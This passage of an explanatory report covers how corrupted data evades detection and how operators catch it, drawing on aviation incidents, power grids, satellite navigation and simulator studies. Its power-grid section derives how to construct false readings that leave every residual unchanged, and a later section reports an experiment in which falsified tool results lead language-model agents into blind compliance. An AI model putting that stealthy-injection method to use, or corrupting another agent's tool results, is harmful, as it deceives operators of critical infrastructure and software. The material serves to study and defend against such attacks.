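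The computers rejected the working sensor's ADR at 08:04:54, about a minute after the nose began to drop. They were already using only the two frozen sensors, so the rejection did not cause the descent, but it made the fault harder to find. The crew told Lufthansa's technicians by text message that the aircraft's fault display showed "PH6 AOA3", which pointed to sensor 3, the only one still working.

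The crew had already confirmed their airspeed by comparing pitch and engine power with the values in their handbook, but the handbook had no procedure for this situation. Resetting two other flight computers made no difference. The technicians suggested calling up the three angles on a cockpit data unit and, if necessary, switching off ADR 3. The crew switched it off at 08:36, saw no change and switched it back on. At 08:52, after reviewing the angles, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. They first suggested switching off both ADRs, then added that switching off ADR 2 alone might be enough.

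At 08:59 the crew switched off ADR 2. The flight controls changed to Alternate Law, a mode with fewer automatic protections, and the pilots no longer had to pull on the stick. The autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely at 09:49. Sensor 1 was still frozen and ADR 1 was still on. The crew had regained normal handling by disabling the function that acted on the bad data, without correcting the data. This took about 55 minutes, which they had only because the commander could hold the aircraft level in the meantime.

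An examination of all three sensors at the manufacturer, attended by the BFU, found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. In December 2014 Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three ADRs if this happened again, and EASA made the procedure mandatory. A later rule from the US Department of Transportation required airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors and to test the heating of some of them.

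Ice had caused the same arrangement to fail before, in a fatal 2008 accident near Perpignan. Sensors 1 and 2 on an A320 stopped moving shortly after the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered the sensor bodies when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, then froze in flight.

Three sensors are still safer than the single angle-of-attack sensor that the Boeing 737 MAX's software acted on, but how much safer depends on how independently they fail. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of freezing on a given flight. If they fail independently, at least two will freeze, enough to defeat a majority vote, on about 3 flights in 100 million. If one freeze in twenty comes from a common cause that affects all three sensors, that cause alone will defeat the vote on 5 flights in a million, more than 160 times as often. A fourth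 sensor of the same design in the same airflow would do little to reduce this risk. A different kind of evidence, such as an angle estimated from speed, weight and pitch, could help more because ice in the vanes would not affect it.

### Errors that fit the model

Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter pointed out in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) that some errors in a power grid's data leave every residual unchanged. The residual test cannot detect these errors, even though it does not depend on a majority.

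In the notation of the previous section, weighted least squares calculates its estimate as

x̂ = Kz, where K = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹.

Multiplying K by H gives

KH = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹(HᵀR⁻¹H) = I,

where I is the identity, the table that leaves any list of numbers as it was. Now add an error a to the readings, and suppose that a = Hc for some list c of n numbers. The new estimate is

K(z + Hc) = Kz + KHc = x̂ + c,

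and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r.

The terms in c cancel. The estimate has moved by c, but every residual is the same as before, and so is J, the sum that the program compares with its threshold. This holds for any c, so lowering the threshold would not help.

In the three-station grid from the previous section, c = (9, 0) raises the estimated flow from A to B by 9 megawatts and does not change the flow from A to C.

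| Meter | Normal reading | Added error | False reading | Value implied by new estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A to B | 41 | 9 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| 2: A to C | 69 | 0 | 69 | 70 | −1 |
| 3: B to C | 31 | −9 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 4: Total leaving A | 110 | 9 | 119 | 119 | 0 |

J is still 3, well below the threshold of 5.99. When meter 1 alone was wrong by the same 9 megawatts, J was 75 and the program identified the faulty meter. Here the operator would see a flow of 49 megawatts instead of 40, four meters that appear to confirm it, and no alarm.

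An ordinary fault is unlikely to produce such a pattern. In this grid, any error that leaves the residuals unchanged must alter at least three of the four readings in fixed proportions, and faults in separate meters are not coordinated in this way. A forger would need to know H and be able to falsify several readings together. Disagreement about how serious the problem is centers on whether anyone could do this in practice. A forger with imperfect knowledge of H might still succeed. If the error is Hc plus a remainder d, only d affects the residuals, and a small d can leave them below the threshold.

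Falsified data can also pass the test when a control centre uses the full nonlinear equations of a real grid instead of the simplified, linear model that H belongs to. The forgery is harder in that case, because an error calculated from the linear model would leave some residual, which would grow with the size of the falsification. But a forger who also knows the current estimate of the grid's state can achieve the same cancellation with the full equations.

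Since the residuals contain no information about c, any defence needs information from elsewhere, which can come from secured meters that nobody can falsify. The added error must be zero at each secured meter, which puts one condition on c. In the example, securing meter 1 forces the first number in c to be zero but leaves the second free, so an error of (0, 5, 5, 5) would still pass. Securing meter 2 as well forces both numbers to be zero, and no hidden error remains. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Rakesh Bobba and colleagues, 2010) showed that, in general, ruling out hidden errors requires only a set of n secured meters whose conditions on c are independent, where n is the number of unknowns in the state, and that such a set is necessary and sufficient. This costs less than securing every meter, but a large grid has thousands of unknowns and would need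 as many secured meters.

Operators could also change H by deliberately altering the electrical properties of some lines, so that an error based on the old H no longer fits. Kate Morrow and colleagues proposed this in *Topology Perturbation for Detecting Malicious Data Injection* (2012). If operators adjust the line from B to C so that it carries 1.2 times its former flow for the same difference in voltage angle, the forged error at meter 3 would have to be −10.8 megawatts to fit the new H, but it is still −9. This 1.8-megawatt discrepancy moves the meter's normalised residual by only about 0.9, far short of the usual limit of 3. If the falsification were ten times as large, the residual would move by about 9 and the test would catch it. The method therefore works best against large falsifications, and operators have to disturb the grid to use it.

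A check that compares new readings with earlier ones, whether or not it uses a learned detector, could catch a sudden jump in the estimated flow from 40 to 49 megawatts. It is less likely to catch a gradual change, which can look like a normal rise in demand. A tighter limit on how much readings may change would also flag real changes, such as those after a line failure, when operators most need the data.

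The same algebra applies to satellite navigation. When a receiver calculates its position from more than four satellites, c can represent a false displacement and clock error. If forged signals all agree on this false position, they leave no unusual residuals, so the receiver's integrity monitoring does not detect them. The motion sensors described in the previous section can help because their measurements do not come from the satellites.

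### Corruption inside the computer

Sensor checks examine data as they enter a computer. The computer then stores the values, combines them and turns the result into a command. Any of these steps can introduce an error that the sensor checks cannot detect.

A computer may store the number 2 as 00000010. If a high-energy particle strikes the memory and flips the second digit from the left, the stored value becomes 01000010, which is 66. The sensors are still correct and agree with each other. Designers can guard against this by storing an extra digit that keeps the number of ones even, so that a single flip makes it odd. They can also have a second processor repeat the calculation. But an extra digit protects only the stored value it belongs to, and a second processor may repeat an error if it runs the same faulty program.

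On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down without a command from its pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the event in a text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Lufthansa 1829 lost about 4,000 feet and nobody was hurt, so altitude loss is a poor guide to injuries.

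JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, records that the autopilot stayed on. After studying the flight data, the airline's technical staff identified ELAC 2, one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers, as the cause and replaced it.

The cause of the fault inside that computer is less clear. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that, according to its analysis of the event, strong solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need to work. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), sent to airlines the same day, identified a vulnerability to solar flares in one combination of hardware and software, the ELAC B running software version L104. That vulnerability does not show that radiation corrupted this computer on this flight.

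The French investigators, the BEA, published a short notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, based on preliminary data from the US authorities. They report that the pitch-down lasted about 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", meaning a change from one of the two computers to the other. This is compatible with Airbus's account, since corrupted data could have caused the switchover. But the switchover could also have had another cause, and the notice does not mention radiation.

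The NTSB has established what happened to the aircraft and the people on board, but not why. In its preliminary report, which AeroInside dates to 29 January 2026, the NTSB cites a preliminary assessment by Airbus that ELAC software design was a possible contributing factor. The report does not mention radiation. Investigators attended an examination of the computers at Thales in France and sent other components to their manufacturers for testing. The investigation was still open in late August 2026, with no final report.

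Regulators acted long before anyone could establish the cause. EASA was concerned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength. On 28 November it issued an emergency directive, *AD No.: 2025-0268-E* (2025), which classed the ELAC B with L104 as affected and the ELAC B with L103+ as serviceable. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where they could do the work. The FAA imposed a similar requirement in the United States.

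Kammel and Philip (2025) reported for Bloomberg that about 6,000 A320 jets might need the fix. According to the aviation news service ch-aviation, the software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* later reported that, by Airbus's count, fewer than 100 aircraft were still awaiting the change. EASA's *AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) kept the original requirements but accepted more types of replacement computer. Reversing the update was enough, which suggests that the update had introduced or exposed the weakness, but this does not show what triggered the event on flight 1230.

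The angle-of-attack spikes on Qantas flight 72 in 2008 came from an air-data unit, so the flight control computers could still filter them. If the corruption on flight 1230 arose inside an ELAC, no check on incoming data could have stopped it. Comparing the aircraft's movement with its intended flight path would still reveal a deviation, and the autopilot used that comparison to make its correction. The pilots had no false reading to notice, and 4 to 5 seconds would have given them little time to diagnose the fault.

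### Inputs accepted without a check

A language model can work as an agent by calling software tools, such as a program that queries a database, and using the results in its answer. It usually receives the results as text. It will use a false result the same way it uses a true one unless a designer adds a check or the model happens to make one.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested how often corrupted tool results lead to wrong answers. In one example, an agent must find the store with the highest revenue. The tool correctly finds Store B, with $450,000, but a program between the tool and the model changes the label to Store A. The tool still reports success, and a range check would pass the result because the amount is correct. The source table is unchanged, so the agent can discover the error by checking the original rows. Other tasks involved totals multiplied by some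 factor, outdated column descriptions, and swapped labels for treatment and control groups.

The experimenters ran each task once with sound results and once with false ones. They counted a run as blind compliance when the agent adopted the false conclusion without pointing out a problem or gathering new evidence. The table gives the figures for GPT-5.4-mini on 118 tasks, in three frameworks for building agents.

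| Framework | Correct with sound results | Correct with false results | Blind compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% |

The blind-compliance rates cover only the runs in which the agent received a false result (between 87 and 101 of the 118). The success rates cover all 118 runs, so they understate how much a false result affects an agent that receives one.

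Blind compliance varied by model as well as by framework. On a smaller set of 34 numerical tasks, it averaged 62% across the three frameworks for GPT-5.4-mini, 40% for Qwen3.6-35B and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also varied greatly by kind of error. Agents blindly accepted 62% of the wrongly scaled totals but none of the swapped column meanings. A total that is too large can look normal, whereas a column with the wrong kind of data may not match its description.

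Tao and Yin then tried three remedies with another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Without any remedy, it answered 89% of the tasks correctly when the tool results were false. Running the task twice and keeping the second answer raised this to 100%. Giving the second run the first answer and telling it to verify that answer resulted in 90%. Adding a general checklist of things to look for resulted in 97%. All three remedies cut blind compliance from 9% to zero, but increased the average time per task from 17 seconds to between 34 and 40.

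The automatic scoring may partly explain why an instruction to verify appeared almost useless. When human judges reviewed 20 of the tasks, they rated every answer from the verification method correct, while the automatic scorer had accepted only 80%. Simply trying again was successful, but the intervening program falsified only one result in this test, so the second run could usually obtain sound data.

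Tao and Yin tested how much this mattered by controlling the evidence available on the second attempt. They used 24 tasks, with two attempts at each. When the second attempt received sound data, rerunning the task succeeded 48 times out of 48, and reviewing the earlier work succeeded 47 times. When every copy of the relevant value was false, both methods failed all 48 times. In a larger set of 1,572 runs, where the program could also falsify later results, the scorer found 101 cases in which an agent checked and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of them, every relevant check had returned corrupted evidence, so checking the same source again would not have helped.

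These rates cannot predict how often agents make such mistakes in everyday work, because the researchers created the errors deliberately and the numerical tables had only 4 to 12 rows. A person could check a table that small at a glance, but an agent working with millions of rows may have no equally simple way to find the correct values.

In medicine, the false information can be part of the question. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks during clinical decision support*. They gave six language models 300 short patient cases written by doctors, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. A prompt designed to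 reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%.

Newer models may do better, but the task is harder than Tao and Yin's in one respect. In their task, an agent can compare a false total with the original table. The patient case has no sound original, so the model has to recognise from its general knowledge that the test or disease does not exist. A model that flags too much may reject a rare but genuine condition.

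## How operators notice or miss corrupted data

People sometimes catch errors that pass every automated check, because they can compare the data with information the machine doesn't use. A pilot can look at the runway, read an instrument that the autopilot doesn't use, or remember that an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. But the pilot still has to look in time and draw the right conclusion.

### Evidence that a person can add

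The view from the window is valuable because no fault in a receiver or computer can alter it. Many runways have a row of four lights whose colours depend on the angle from which the pilot sees them. Two red and two white lights mean the aircraft is on the correct descent path, and four white lights mean it is too high. A pilot who has followed a false guidance signal above the correct path will see four white lights, though cloud may hide them until the last minute or two before landing.

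A second instrument helps if it works differently from the one in doubt, but it must also provide information about the same quantity. The airspeed check on Lufthansa 1829, for example, could not reveal that the angle-of-attack sensors had frozen.

Operators can notice corrupted data without checking another instrument if they know from experience what is plausible. In *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020), a University of Oxford simulator study, airline pilots received repeated orders to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. Some said they normally get at most one such order a year, so several in half an hour suggested that the system was wrong. A designer could program a rule like this but would have to think of it beforehand, whereas a person can apply general experience to a case that nobody foresaw. However, a true reading can also be unusual, and someone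 who relies on experience alone may reject it.

### From an oddity to its cause

Suppose a driver has covered 400 kilometres since filling the tank, and the fuel gauge still shows full. The driver notices because they expected a lower reading. Someone else may have refilled the car, or the gauge may be stuck. The driver can ask the rest of the family, and if nobody has refilled the car, the driver should stop trusting the gauge.

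*Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) describes the same steps using Grazioli's 2004 model of how people detect deception on the internet. People continually compare what they see with what they expect. When the two differ, they think of possible explanations, test each against some criterion, and combine those that survive into a judgement about whether the information is deceptive. The process can fail at any step. A driver who never looks at the gauge will not notice that its reading is odd, and one who has never heard of a stuck gauge may settle on the wrong explanation. Gontar and colleagues consider it essential that the explanations a person thinks of include the right one.

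They tested this with 22 pilots, who flew a simulator alone and by hand towards a radio beacon near Munich. The approach required a left turn 3.8 nautical miles before the beacon. For half the pilots, the needle pointing to the beacon swung 180 degrees when they were still 8 miles away. A needle normally does this when the aircraft passes over the beacon, so a pilot who trusted the needle would conclude that the turn was overdue. But a correctly flown approach never reaches the beacon, so the needle should not have swung. Pilots could also check their position with other beacons or by descending below the cloud.

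Each pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. In the warning, an air traffic controller said that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack", gave no details and ended radio contact. After the exclusion of one pilot who did not meet the entry requirements, these were the numbers who turned at the right point:

| Needle | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| False swing | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
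| Normal | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

When the needle was false, three more pilots succeeded with a warning than without one. Three pilots turned at the wrong point when the needle was normal and the warning was false. Neither result was statistically significant, so the experiment cannot establish that warnings help or that false warnings harm. Pilots did fail significantly more often with a false needle (9 of 20 flights) than with a normal one (3 of 22), although the test treats each pilot's two flights as if they came from different people.

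Many of the pilots who faced the false needle trusted it and turned at once. Gontar and colleagues conclude that pilots did not consider a cyber-attack when they tried to explain the problem. Lack of experience does not explain the failures, since the pilots who faced the false needle had flown about 6,060 hours on average, compared with 950 in the other group.

Looking for an explanation also takes attention away from flying. An eye tracker recorded where the pilots looked during the 25 seconds after the needle swung. Without a warning, pilots with a false needle gave 35% of their attention to the basic instruments for speed, altitude and attitude, compared with 60% for pilots with a normal needle. A pilot busy with one suspect reading may therefore be slower to notice other problems.

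### False data without an alarm

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave 30 student pilots false data in a simulated Cessna 172, a small training aircraft. Seven were beginners without a licence, 14 had a private licence, and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor rating. Each student flew three flights, and no alarm sounded.

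| Flight | False data | Evidence against them |
|---|---|---|
| Naples to Fort Myers, Florida | Distance, time and course, leading to the wrong airport | The moving map showed the true track |
| Approach to Tampa in poor visibility | Airspeed too high, and a course leading to the parallel runway | Engine power had not risen, and a separate indicator showed a lower speed |
| Take-off from Daytona Beach | Airspeed falling to 60 knots and then to zero | The engine was running normally |

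The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. Beginners took 52.3 seconds, the intermediate group 46.9 and the advanced group 42.0. At 100 knots, roughly the speed planned for the flight to Fort Myers, an aircraft covers about 2.4 kilometres in 46.7 seconds.

All 30 appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Durieux and colleagues attribute this to a lack of awareness of spoofing, but on two of the flights the assumption was sensible. An aircraft normally measures its airspeed with air-pressure sensors, not GPS, so false satellite signals alone would not make the airspeed reading fall to zero. The experimenters produced that reading by changing the simulator's data directly. Only the flight to Fort Myers closely resembled what false GPS signals could do to a real aircraft.

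The students' later actions mattered more than their initial guess. Some followed the false course, or began the wrong emergency procedure while a working instrument showed the correct speed. The most serious errors included a dangerously low approach and a steep dive to regain speed the aircraft had never lost. More experienced students made fewer of these mistakes and were more likely to radio for help when unsure.

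The effect of experience on response time is less certain than the reported result suggests. Durieux and colleagues give a very large test statistic and a critical value of 7.71, but a comparison of 30 people in three groups would have a critical value of about 3.35. They also found that students who spent more time looking at the main flight display took longer to detect the problem, but the correlation was only 0.189, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in detection time.

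The students often seemed to look for evidence that supported their first explanation. This tendency, called confirmation bias, appeared about equally often at all levels of experience, while signs of overconfidence and of fixing on one display became rarer with experience. However, a single analyst judged whether each bias was present, without a validated measure. The researchers treat these results as ideas for further study.

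Other features of the experiment made spoofing easier or harder to detect than in a real flight. The simulator could not falsify the moving map, whereas real spoofing can move the aircraft's symbol on a map that takes its position from GPS. A student who compared the map with the main display therefore had better evidence than a real pilot might have. But the students had no alarms, backup navigation systems or air traffic controllers to help them. The response times are weak evidence of how quickly an airline crew would notice spoofing.

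The pilots in the Oxford study were more experienced. All 30 were airline pilots who were, or had recently been, qualified on the Airbus A320. Each flew three half-hour flights, with a different false signal on each. On one flight, the false signal affected the glide slope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The false beam led to a point about 2 kilometres too far along, which kept the aircraft about 107 metres above the correct path. The rate of descent was normal, and no alarm sounded.

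Twenty-six pilots abandoned their first approach and went around. The other four landed, but they were not deceived either. They noticed they were too high and could see the runway well enough to correct their path by eye.

However, the pilots noticed the error late. Those who went around did so at an average height of 930 feet (283 metres), a little over a minute before landing. Many said everything had seemed normal until they saw the lights beside the runway. Some thought very low visibility would have made the error hard to identify until very late in the approach. A false path ending before the runway would be even more dangerous because it could lead the aircraft into the ground.

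### When the corrupted data are a warning

In the other two flights in the Oxford study, the false information came as an alarm. The pilots could not miss it, but they had to decide whether to obey it.

On one flight, the terrain warning system gave a false "pull up" alarm when the pilots were about 500 feet above the ground on a normal approach. Twenty pilots went around, most of them before descending about another 100 feet. The other ten landed. Seven of these had recognised the alarm as false, and five said that good weather had made them confident enough to ignore it. Procedures allow crews to ignore the alarm below 1,000 feet if they are certain of their position.

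When the alarm returned on the second approach, 11 of the 20 pilots who had gone around switched the system off, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and one went around again before switching it off on the third attempt. Going around the first time was reasonable even though the alarm was false, because it used some fuel and took a few minutes, whereas ignoring a true alarm could have killed everyone on board.

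False collision warnings were harder to deal with. The experimenters planned ten encounters with aircraft that did not exist. The collision avoidance system first announces nearby traffic and then, if the other aircraft comes closer, orders a climb or descent. All but one pilot followed these orders while they left the system fully on. On average, pilots obeyed more than four orders before reducing the alert level.

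By the end of the flight, 15 pilots had set the system to announce traffic without giving orders, and 11 had switched it off. Four left it fully on. Three of them suspected the warnings were false but thought it too risky to change the setting, and the fourth did not know the simulator allowed it. Two pilots returned to the departure airport. Six took avoiding action beyond what the system ordered, such as climbing above their planned altitude, which could have brought them closer to real aircraft.

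Most pilots recognised that the warnings were false. The intruders moved strangely, appeared far too often, and did not show up for air traffic control. But each clue became convincing only with repetition or outside help, and pilots have only seconds to respond to an order to climb or descend. A pilot may not be sure until the fourth false order, and so has to respond to the earlier ones without knowing they are false.

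*Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that pilots switched off the affected safety system in 38% of cases. This matches the counts for two of the systems: 12 pilots switched off the terrain warning and 11 the collision warning, or 23 of 60 cases. Adding the 11 pilots who stopped using the instrument landing system altogether after the false glide slope gives 34 of 90, also 38%.

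Switching off a system that keeps giving false alarms can be a correct response to corrupted data, but it also removes protection against real hazards. The pilots who silenced the terrain warning were mostly sure where they were, and the land around the airport was fairly flat. The same decision would be riskier among mountains or in cloud. Many pilots said collision warnings made them choose between losing part of the system's protection and having too little time for their other work.

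These pilots may have been quicker to doubt their instruments than they would be at work, because they knew the study was about cyber-attacks. They also flew alone, with controls that were not specific to an Airbus, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by this. A second pilot could have shared the work or noticed a clue that the first missed.

### Comparing the camera with the map

A drone operator can't look outside the aircraft directly, but can check the map against the camera feed. False GPS signals can change the drone's position on the map without changing what the camera shows. If the map shows the drone over a road junction and the camera shows open water, one of them must be wrong.

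Researchers at Duke University studied 36 volunteers whose only training was a tutorial and a practice session. Each volunteer controlled three simulated drones in one 18-minute session and six in another. They steered the drones around hazards, counted road junctions at assigned targets and dealt with alerts that a drone might be receiving false GPS signals. Each volunteer received 15 alerts over the two sessions, eight true and seven false. To check an alert, they could compare the drone's camera picture with its reported position.

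The volunteers recognised 78% of the true alerts and 84% of the false ones. Overall, they were right about 81% of the time, compared with 53% if they had believed every alert. When they judged a drone to be under attack, they were correct in about 85% of cases, but the drone was also under attack in about 23% of the cases where they dismissed the alert.

The most useful landmarks were unusual road patterns. Volunteers used them in 59% of their checks and reached the right answer in 86% of those checks. The success rate was 81% with distinctive buildings and 80% with coastlines. An operator could also steer the suspect drone towards a good landmark and watch whether the landmark moved past in the expected direction. This gives better evidence than waiting over featureless ground, but it takes time and works only if the operator can still steer the drone.

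People who took longer over a decision were less often right, probably because difficult cases took more time and produced more errors. Hurrying would therefore not necessarily improve their judgement. Those who spent longer counting junctions were worse at recognising attacks, and frequent video-game players were better. Controlling six drones instead of three led to much more damage from hazards but had no significant effect on the accuracy of the checks.

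Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, used a statistical model to infer operators' strategies from their actions. They found two dominant strategies for detecting attacks, with no significant difference in how often they led to the right answer. Designers might therefore do better to make detection easier, for example by marking good landmarks on the map, than to require one strategy.

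The detection rates apply to large deviations, because a drone under attack turned between 30 and 60 degrees away from its planned course. After flying a kilometre, a drone 30 degrees off would be 500 metres to one side of its course. At 2 degrees it would be only 35 metres to one side, and the camera picture might still match the map. The alerts also told the volunteers when to look and which drone to check, so the experiment measured how well people judge an alert and did not test whether they would notice false positions without one.

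### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next day it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship's log shows that its GPS receiver had stopped providing valid satellite positions early in the afternoon of 9 June, about 33 hours before the grounding.

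The receiver kept showing a position, now estimated by dead reckoning from the ship's last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not properly account for wind and current, which pushed the ship west of its planned route. The error reached 17 miles in 33 hours, a drift of about half a knot, which is too slow for anyone to feel.

When the receiver lost the satellite signal, it chirped for one second and displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen. It could also trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The officers on watch all knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them. They were also familiar with losses of GPS, which usually lasted a few minutes.

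The ship's autopilot checked the GPS position against its own dead-reckoning position and would sound an alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. This could catch a sudden jump in the GPS position, but the receiver was now using dead reckoning too. Both calculations relied on the ship's heading and speed, so they shared the same error and continued to agree. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had expected it to signal a loss of GPS in other ways, such as by sending blank positions.

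The crew had more evidence than the autopilot, especially during the last few hours.

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target appears about where the first buoy of the shipping lane should be, but glare hides it from view | The chief officer takes it for the expected buoy |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports but does nothing more |
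| About 21:45 | The second officer has not seen the next buoy | He tells the master that he has |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report but does nothing more |
| 22:20 | The ship swerves unexpectedly | The second officer switches to manual steering |

The radar target was probably another buoy, which lay about 15 miles from the expected one and close to the ship's true track. It appeared at the time, distance and bearing that the chief officer expected, so it seemed to confirm the GPS position. The yellow light should have raised doubts. The red lights were stronger evidence that the position was wrong, because they came from radio towers on Nantucket, which are not normally visible from the shipping lane 30 miles away.

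The second officer noticed that the second buoy was missing. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on course and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". This explanation accounted for the missing buoy without casting doubt on the GPS. He could have checked the GPS against the ship's other navigation receiver, which used land-based radio stations, but he did not normally do so.

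The master was more careful, but his seemingly independent checks all relied on the same false GPS position. He asked repeatedly about the buoys, looked at the positions the officers had plotted on the chart from GPS, and studied the map on the radar display, which also used GPS. Even the buoy reports depended on it, since one officer had used the GPS position to identify a radar target, and the other had used it as a reason to report a buoy he had not seen.

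The land-based receiver gave the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of only about a mile. This is hard to reconcile with the error of at least 15 miles that the master found a few hours later, because a gap growing at half a knot would have widened by only two or three miles in between. The depth alarm could also have warned the crew, because the ship crossed shallow water in the hour before it ran aground. But investigators found the alarm set to zero, the usual setting in port, instead of the three metres beneath the keel that the officers normally used at sea.

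The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on automation, inadequate training by the cruise line, defects in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. The crew had far more time to notice the error than the pilots in the simulator experiments. Nearly two hours passed between the lookouts' report of the yellow light and the grounding, and comparing the two receivers would have taken only a moment.

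### Detecting an error and identifying its cause

An operator detects corrupted data by noticing that two pieces of information disagree. To diagnose the problem, the operator must also decide which one is wrong and why. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* noticed that the radar and the GPS disagreed but blamed the radar. Nearly all the student pilots' first guesses would have led them to doubt an instrument, which was useful even when they were wrong about the reason.

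Crews do not always need a precise diagnosis. After the false glide slope, eight of the Oxford pilots decided that only the vertical guidance was wrong and kept using the lateral guidance from the same landing system. Another 11 could not identify the problem precisely, so they abandoned the whole system and used satellite navigation or guidance from controllers. Both decisions worked. Smith and colleagues argue that crews should handle an attack much as they would a fault. This is reasonable when the crew have a sound alternative and enough fuel and time to use it.

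The cause of the corruption matters when it determines which other data are wrong. If one GPS receiver has failed, the pilot can switch to another, but switching will not help if both receivers are accepting false signals.

Suppose a ground beacon shows that a GPS position is wrong, and receiver failures are 20 times as common as spoofing in that area. The wrong position alone fits both explanations, so the odds of spoofing are 1 to 20. The pilot then reads a second GPS receiver and finds the same wrong position. If this would happen in 90% of spoofing cases but in only 1% of receiver failures, the new odds are

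1/20 × 0.90/0.01 = 4.5.

Spoofing is now 4.5 times as likely as a receiver failure. But a pilot who has not considered spoofing may see that two receivers match and one beacon differs, and conclude that the beacon is wrong.

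## How an automated verdict changes the operator's judgement

Operators often see an automated verdict, such as an alarm, a diagnosis or a recommended action, when they judge suspect data. A correct verdict can alert them to a problem they would have missed, but a wrong one can lead them to reject sound data or keep using corrupted data, even when evidence against the verdict is available.

### Wrong cues and missing cues

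An operator makes a *commission error* by following a wrong cue, as when a driver turns onto a closed road because the navigation app recommends it. An *omission error* is a failure to act because no cue came, as when a driver misses a signposted turn because the app gave no instruction.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study of commission errors. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine, so some pilots would have made the mistake even without the automated advice.

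When the dispute is about data, a false alarm can cause a commission error, in which the operator discards sound data, and a miss can cause an omission error, in which the operator goes on using corrupted data. The crew of Lufthansa 1829 followed a wrong cue from the fault display and switched off the unit connected to their only working angle-of-attack sensor. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made an omission error by not properly checking their GPS position when no alarm sounded.

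Jovchevski and colleagues count such errors as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available, so a pilot who follows a wrong instruction that every instrument supports is not biased. They also suggest excluding errors that result from an unreasonable workload. By the same reasoning, an operator who has four seconds to act is not biased for skipping a check that takes ten.

### Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence

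Trust in an alarm involves two separate habits. *Compliance* means acting on the alarm when it sounds, and *reliance* means carrying on without extra checks while it is silent. People with a smoke detector comply by leaving the house when it goes off, and rely on it by going to sleep without checking the kitchen.

False alarms mainly reduce compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, people will stop leaving the house when they hear it, though they may still sleep well because such a sensitive detector is unlikely to miss a real fire. Misses mainly reduce reliance, the assumption that there is no problem while the alarm is silent. People whose detector stays silent while a pan burns may start checking the kitchen before bed, but they will still leave at once when it sounds.

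Lowering the detection threshold therefore tends to strengthen reliance and weaken compliance. An operator can reasonably have a lot of one and little of the other. In the base-rate example in the first section, only 9% of the alarms were true but silence was almost always right, so it would make sense to check each alarm before acting but trust the silence.

Reliance and compliance are not fully independent. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, note that false alerts are especially noticeable and may reduce trust in the system that produces them. That could weaken reliance as well as compliance. A miss affects reliance only if someone discovers it. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* learned of their autopilot's miss only after the ship had run aground.

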